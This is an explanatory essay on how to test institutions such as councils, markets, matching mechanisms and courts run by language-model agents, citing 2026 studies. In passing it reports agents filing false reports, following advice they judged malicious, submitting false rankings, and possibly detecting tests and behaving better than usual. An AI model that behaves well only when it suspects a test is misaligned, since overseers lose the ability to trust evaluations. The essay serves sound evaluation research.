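The most useful planted case is one that careful and careless agents would decide differently. Xie and colleagues took 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had a model write four new reviews of each. Three were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and supported it. An agent that only counted votes would side with the three. On average, agents sided with them 48 per cent of the time, ranging from 20 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 per cent for GLM-5.3.

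A model that agrees with the three vague reviews may be right, since the conference may have been wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore also had each model decide from the paper alone. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the conference just as often without any reviews, so the vague majority had no overall effect on it. The vague reviews raised GLM-5.3's disagreement with the conference by 47 points.

When Xie and colleagues told the programme chair to override recommendations that merely counted votes, agents followed the vague majority only 28 per cent of the time. But they also followed a majority with specific arguments less often, 91 per cent of the time instead of 99. An experimenter who planted only bad proposals would miss this drop, and would give a perfect score to a council that rejected everything. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Giving a reviewer an explicit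 menu of actions stopped one of two models from turning correct decisions into wrong ones, but that model then also declined to make useful corrections.

Votes may also depend on who makes a proposal. In the negotiations that *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes, agents accepted between 15.0 and 28.2 per cent of an adversary's proposals and between 47.7 and 60.4 per cent of those from honest negotiators, counting only offers that were better for the voter than no deal. The agents were clearly not rubber-stamping, but they were turning down acceptable offers from a negotiator they distrusted, which may be wise in a long negotiation. An experimenter could test how much the content of an offer matters by attaching the adversary's name to an honest negotiator's offer.

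An agent that approves a bad proposal may know that the proposal is bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports on agents that could be swayed by both good and bad advice. When researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average was 0.537 for helpful advice and −0.473 for malicious advice. These agents already had the information they needed to refuse, so better information would not necessarily help them.

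### Taking the institution away

One test is to disable an institution and see what changes. An experimenter can remove a council, much as the Green Revolution sidelined Bali's water temples, or let it vote without carrying out its decisions, much as exemptions left the nurses' attendance scheme in Rajasthan with hardly any penalties. If nothing changes, the institution was probably adding little under those conditions. A change is harder to interpret, because removing one part often affects others. When Rehm replaced the vote in his fishery with a single ruler, for example, the group also passed slightly fewer laws, 3.27 a game instead of 3.73.

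Han used a third method, keeping the procedure but spoiling the information it relied on. In one experiment, agents reported evidence to a shared record, and one report misstated what its author had seen. A check of the report's format let the error through, while a check against the original evidence caught it, a difference that counting the checks would not have revealed. With the check against the evidence, the final answers were correct 50 percentage points more often.

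Han summarises such comparisons in one number:

Γ = (*V* − *V*₀) − (*B* − *B*₀)

*V* is the group's accuracy with the working institution and *B* its accuracy with the spoiled version. *V*₀ and *B*₀ are the accuracies without an institution under the same two conditions. A large Γ shows that the institution's effect depends on the information it is supposed to use, but not that the institution helps. Suppose a group gets 50 per cent of answers right without an institution, 50 per cent with the working one and 20 per cent with the spoiled one. Γ is then 30 points, even though the working institution has not improved accuracy. Researchers therefore also need to report the plain gain, *V* − *V*₀.

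Han also simulated penalties for false reports, using simple programmed agents. Auditing 10 per cent of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent. When the audits could not detect a false report, penalties of any size had no effect, which was almost inevitable because the penalty never fell on anyone. Language-model agents might still respond to the threat, at least until they learned, as the nurses did, that it was empty.

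### An invented council

The following example is invented. A simulated town has a council, and a researcher runs the town many times under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average share of agents that survive |
|---|---|
| There is no council | 40% |
| The council debates and votes, but nobody enforces the result | 58% |
| The council debates, and the software enforces a random proposal | 45% |
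| The council debates and votes, and the software enforces the result | 60% |

Survival rose by 20 percentage points between the first and last arrangements. It rose 18 points without any enforcement, and enforcement added the other 2. Comparing only the first and last arrangements would wrongly credit the town's laws with the whole gain.

The 18 points are the combined effect of the debate and the vote. The agents may have learned something useful from one another in the debate, or they may have voluntarily followed the result of the vote, as Igbo villagers did with decisions they accepted. A fifth arrangement, with a debate but no vote, would help separate these explanations. Fear of punishment may also account for some of the 18 points if what the researcher tells the agents leads them to believe, wrongly, that the software will enforce the vote.

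The council's laws beat random ones by 15 points, but this is weak evidence that the council chooses well, because random laws do harm. They cut survival from 58 to 45 per cent, so a council that debated and passed nothing would have beaten them by 13 points. A fairer baseline would be to enforce laws that a council passed in another run of the same town. These would be about as sensible as the council's own laws, but not chosen for the current situation.

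The researcher also has to run the town often enough. The unit to count is the town, because its agents share the same harvests, laws and disasters. If a town of 100 agents starves, that is one observation, not 100. The number of runs needed for each arrangement is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of survival between runs and δ is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (the test's power).

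If σ is 15 points, detecting the 18-point effect of debating and voting takes about 11 runs per arrangement, while detecting the 2-point effect of enforcement takes about 880. A researcher who made 20 runs of each could be fairly confident that the council helped. The estimate for enforcement would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would be compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm. Starting matched runs from the same conditions can reduce the number needed if towns that start alike tend to end alike. Emergence AI's published figures cover one run of each town, so they can't be used to estimate σ.

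### Changing only the rules of a market

Chupilkin's experiment comes close to this design, although every version has an institution. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade one unit per period. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the largest possible total gain is 120. Chupilkin used four models from 2025 and changed only the rules of exchange, keeping the values, costs and basic instructions the same.

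| Market | How it works | Share of possible gains achieved | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Software collects sealed offers and matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices | 88.6% | 63.8–100% |
| Continuous double auction | Traders arrive one at a time and accept an offer or post their own | 71.5% | 35.2–89.1% |
| Posted offers | Sellers set prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 54.8–74.8% |
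| Posted bids | Buyers set prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 51.1–85.8% |
| Bargaining in pairs | Each buyer meets a random seller, and both name a price | 56.4% | 33.2–81.0% |

The rules affected who benefited. Buyers received 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers set the prices, but 14.3 per cent when buyers set them. Most of the gains went to the side that did not set the prices, so a buyer and a seller could reasonably disagree about which market worked.

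Some of the differences would remain with perfect agents, because random pairing sometimes matches a keen buyer with an expensive seller. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, bargaining would achieve only 84.4 per cent of the possible gains on average. Gemini's 81.0 per cent was therefore close to the limit, while Claude Sonnet's 33.2 per cent was far below it. In the double auction, Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4 per cent and Gemini 35.2 per cent. A researcher who tested only one kind of market would have misjudged at least one model.

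The call market may work even with unskilled agents, since the software does the matching. Chupilkin could check this by replacing the agents with simple programs that bid at random within their limits. The prompts also named each institution as well as giving its rules, so some of the differences may come from text about double auctions or bargaining in the models' training data.

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) describes a related experiment with teams of agents working under the rules of seven historical political institutions. With the same model, the best institution beat the worst by more than 57 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst of seven is likely to be large, and it does not show that even the best was better than having no institution.

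### Raising the load

Customs officers in Kenya and Pakistan could enforce rising tariffs only up to a limit. An experimenter can look for a similar limit in a council by giving it more proposals, offering its members larger bribes or making food scarcer until it can no longer cope. A council may look sound because it has only handled easy cases. The laws in Rehm's fishery, for example, made no clear difference once fish were scarce.

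Any institution fails under a heavy enough load, so a failure means little unless a better result was possible. In Rehm's harshest version, more groups survived intact when the models reasoned for longer, which shows that the ordinary groups had missed some chances to do so.

Extra safeguards may also add to the load. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* reports that review stages improved the work under some conditions and set off runaway loops of failure under others. Such a loop might start, for example, if a reviewer keeps returning work that its author does not know how to fix. The same reviewer would pass a test that included only simple tasks.

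### Useless steps and human names

The transparent puzzle box let children and chimpanzees see that one step did nothing. For agents, the equivalent might be a rule requiring them to copy every decision into an archive. The experimenter would then let them see from the program's code that no person or program reads the archive. Agents that then stop copying decisions into it are probably responding to what the step does.

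Agents that keep copying may not have understood, or they may just be following instructions, as developers train them to do. The experimenter should therefore tell them that they are free to change the procedure. Agents that stop copying may not have understood either, because they may take any remark about the archive as a hint to stop. To check for this, a comparison group should see equally detailed code in which another program does use the archive. If those agents also stop copying, they are responding to the hint rather than the evidence, and have dropped a step that the other program relies on.

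Another test keeps an institution's rules but removes the names borrowed from human institutions. The Chinese firms that called themselves limited liability companies had adopted the name without the legal arrangement. An experimenter can do the reverse by calling a court "procedure B" and its judge "agent four" while keeping their powers and evidence the same. If the decisions stay as good, the rules were enough without the names.

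Even if the decisions get worse, the court may have been a working institution. The word "judge" may prompt a model to hear both sides, an instruction the written rules omit. Adding that instruction to procedure B would show whether the name had served only as shorthand for it. The new wording may also be harder to follow, so the experimenter should first check that the agents can explain the rules correctly.

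### Markets with known properties

For some institutions, mathematicians have proved what should happen if everyone behaves sensibly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests several that assign people to jobs or schools without using prices. In one, deferred acceptance, each student first applies to their favourite school. The school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. It can later drop that student for an applicant it ranks higher. The process ends when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

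If everyone ranks truthfully, the result is stable, meaning no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. No student can do better by submitting a false ranking, but human participants in experiments often submit one anyway.

| Mechanism | Can a false ranking help? | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| A variant that gets more students a school they prefer | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
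| Random serial dictatorship (applicants choose in random order) | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures for the first two mechanisms come from an experiment with the same instructions and preferences. Those for the third come from studies with different instructions, so the comparison is looser.

Hoshino and colleagues ran each market 100 times in every setting, with five applicants and five places. Deferred acceptance gave a stable result at least 86 per cent of the time. When agents instead negotiated freely with partners assigned at random, the best setting reached only 60 per cent. This comparison is one way to test the effect of removing the institution, but the high figure for deferred acceptance is not surprising, because the software carried out the procedure. The theorem guarantees stability if the agents report their true rankings, so the part that needed testing was whether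 they did.

The agents' honesty did not always follow the theory. In top trading cycles, a mechanism where applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools, a false ranking never helps. But Gemini was less truthful there than in the variant of deferred acceptance where a false ranking sometimes helps. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the rules may have been too complicated for the agents. In the Boston mechanism, where each round's admissions are final, a false ranking often pays off. Many agents submitted one there and usually benefited, so their honesty elsewhere was not simply habit.

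The same rules also gave different results under different names. Hoshino and colleagues described the market as one for jobs, high-school places or nursery places. Results were efficient (no applicant could do better without another doing worse) 60.3 per cent of the time in the job market and about 67 per cent in the other two. Agents were also less truthful in the job market, and this difference came mainly from GPT. The comparison only partly tests the effect of names, because it replaced one human setting with another.

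### When the problem goes away

An experimenter can test an institution by removing or reversing the problem it is supposed to solve and seeing whether its decisions change. The water temples, for example, coordinate planting partly to starve pests. Without the pests, neighbouring villages would do better to plant at different times, which would make the water easier to share, so a temple calendar that still served the harvest would change. In a simulated fishery, a disease might start to spread whenever fish were plentiful, so the council would need to allow larger catches. If it kept voting for smaller ones, it would be repeating a familiar answer instead of responding to the new problem.

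In Rehm's experiment, agents supported expulsion more when fish were scarce, as one would hope. He compared a law that would expel an agent in a later round with a similar law that would let the agent catch more fish. The expulsion law received 22.6 points less support than the other law when fish were plentiful and expulsion could achieve nothing, but 2.8 points more when the lake could not feed everyone. Agents' willingness to accept their own immediate expulsion also rose with scarcity, from 4 to 34 per cent. They may have worked out the consequences, or the description of a failing lake may have been enough to make sacrifice seem appropriate. Giving agents a misleading description with the same numbers would help to separate these explanations.

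Agents can sometimes solve the problem without the institution. When Hoshino and colleagues let applicants choose whom to negotiate with, almost every result was stable in three settings, so deferred acceptance could improve little. Each of the three used one of the two simplest sets of preferences, and deferred acceptance did better in every other setting.

A more capable model can also make an institution unnecessary. Han tested three institutions that organised information for the agents, such as one that kept a shared record up to date. DeepSeek V3.2 depended heavily on them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did just as well from the raw records. With only ten matched runs for each, the tests could have missed small benefits, but a designer who replaces the model should still retest the institution.

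An institution may still be worth keeping after its problem has gone, just as a fire drill can be worth holding in a year without fires. The test is more informative if the experimenter later brings the problem back without warning and compares a town that kept its council with one that abolished it.

### Models that recognise the test

Hoshino and colleagues did not name the mechanisms in their prompts or tell the agents that honesty was the best strategy, but some agents mentioned both in their reasoning. The agents' training data probably covered deferred acceptance, and they may have been reciting the textbook answer without working out why it applied. Recitation cannot explain everything, since honesty is also the textbook answer for top trading cycles.

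For someone using a school-admissions system, it may not matter why the agents are honest, and Hoshino and colleagues even suggest publishing explanations of good mechanisms so that future models will learn them. But the reason matters when a real system differs from the textbook. Suppose the software lets each student list only two of the five schools. A student whose two favourites are both popular may end up with no place, and could do better by listing a safer school second. Agents that still list their two favourites because "honesty is the best strategy" are repeating advice that was right for the textbook system but not for this one. Agents that choose a safer school when it improves their chances have at least taken account of the new rule.

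Tests that use familiar cases have a similar problem. Xie and colleagues planted a false fact in lawyers' arguments from real United States Supreme Court cases, and the agents acting as judges repeated it as true in only 2.9 per cent of rulings. The judges could check the correct record, so the low rate may reflect careful work. But models may also remember famous cases, so a fairer test would include unpublished disputes.

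A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. This is more likely if the planted flaws are much cruder than the mistakes in ordinary proposals. Asking the agents afterwards whether they suspected a test may help, although their answers may be unreliable and the question may suggest the idea. A better method is to hide an occasional bad proposal among the council's normal business, written in the same style as the rest. The experimenter must then make sure the software does not carry out the proposal if the council approves it.
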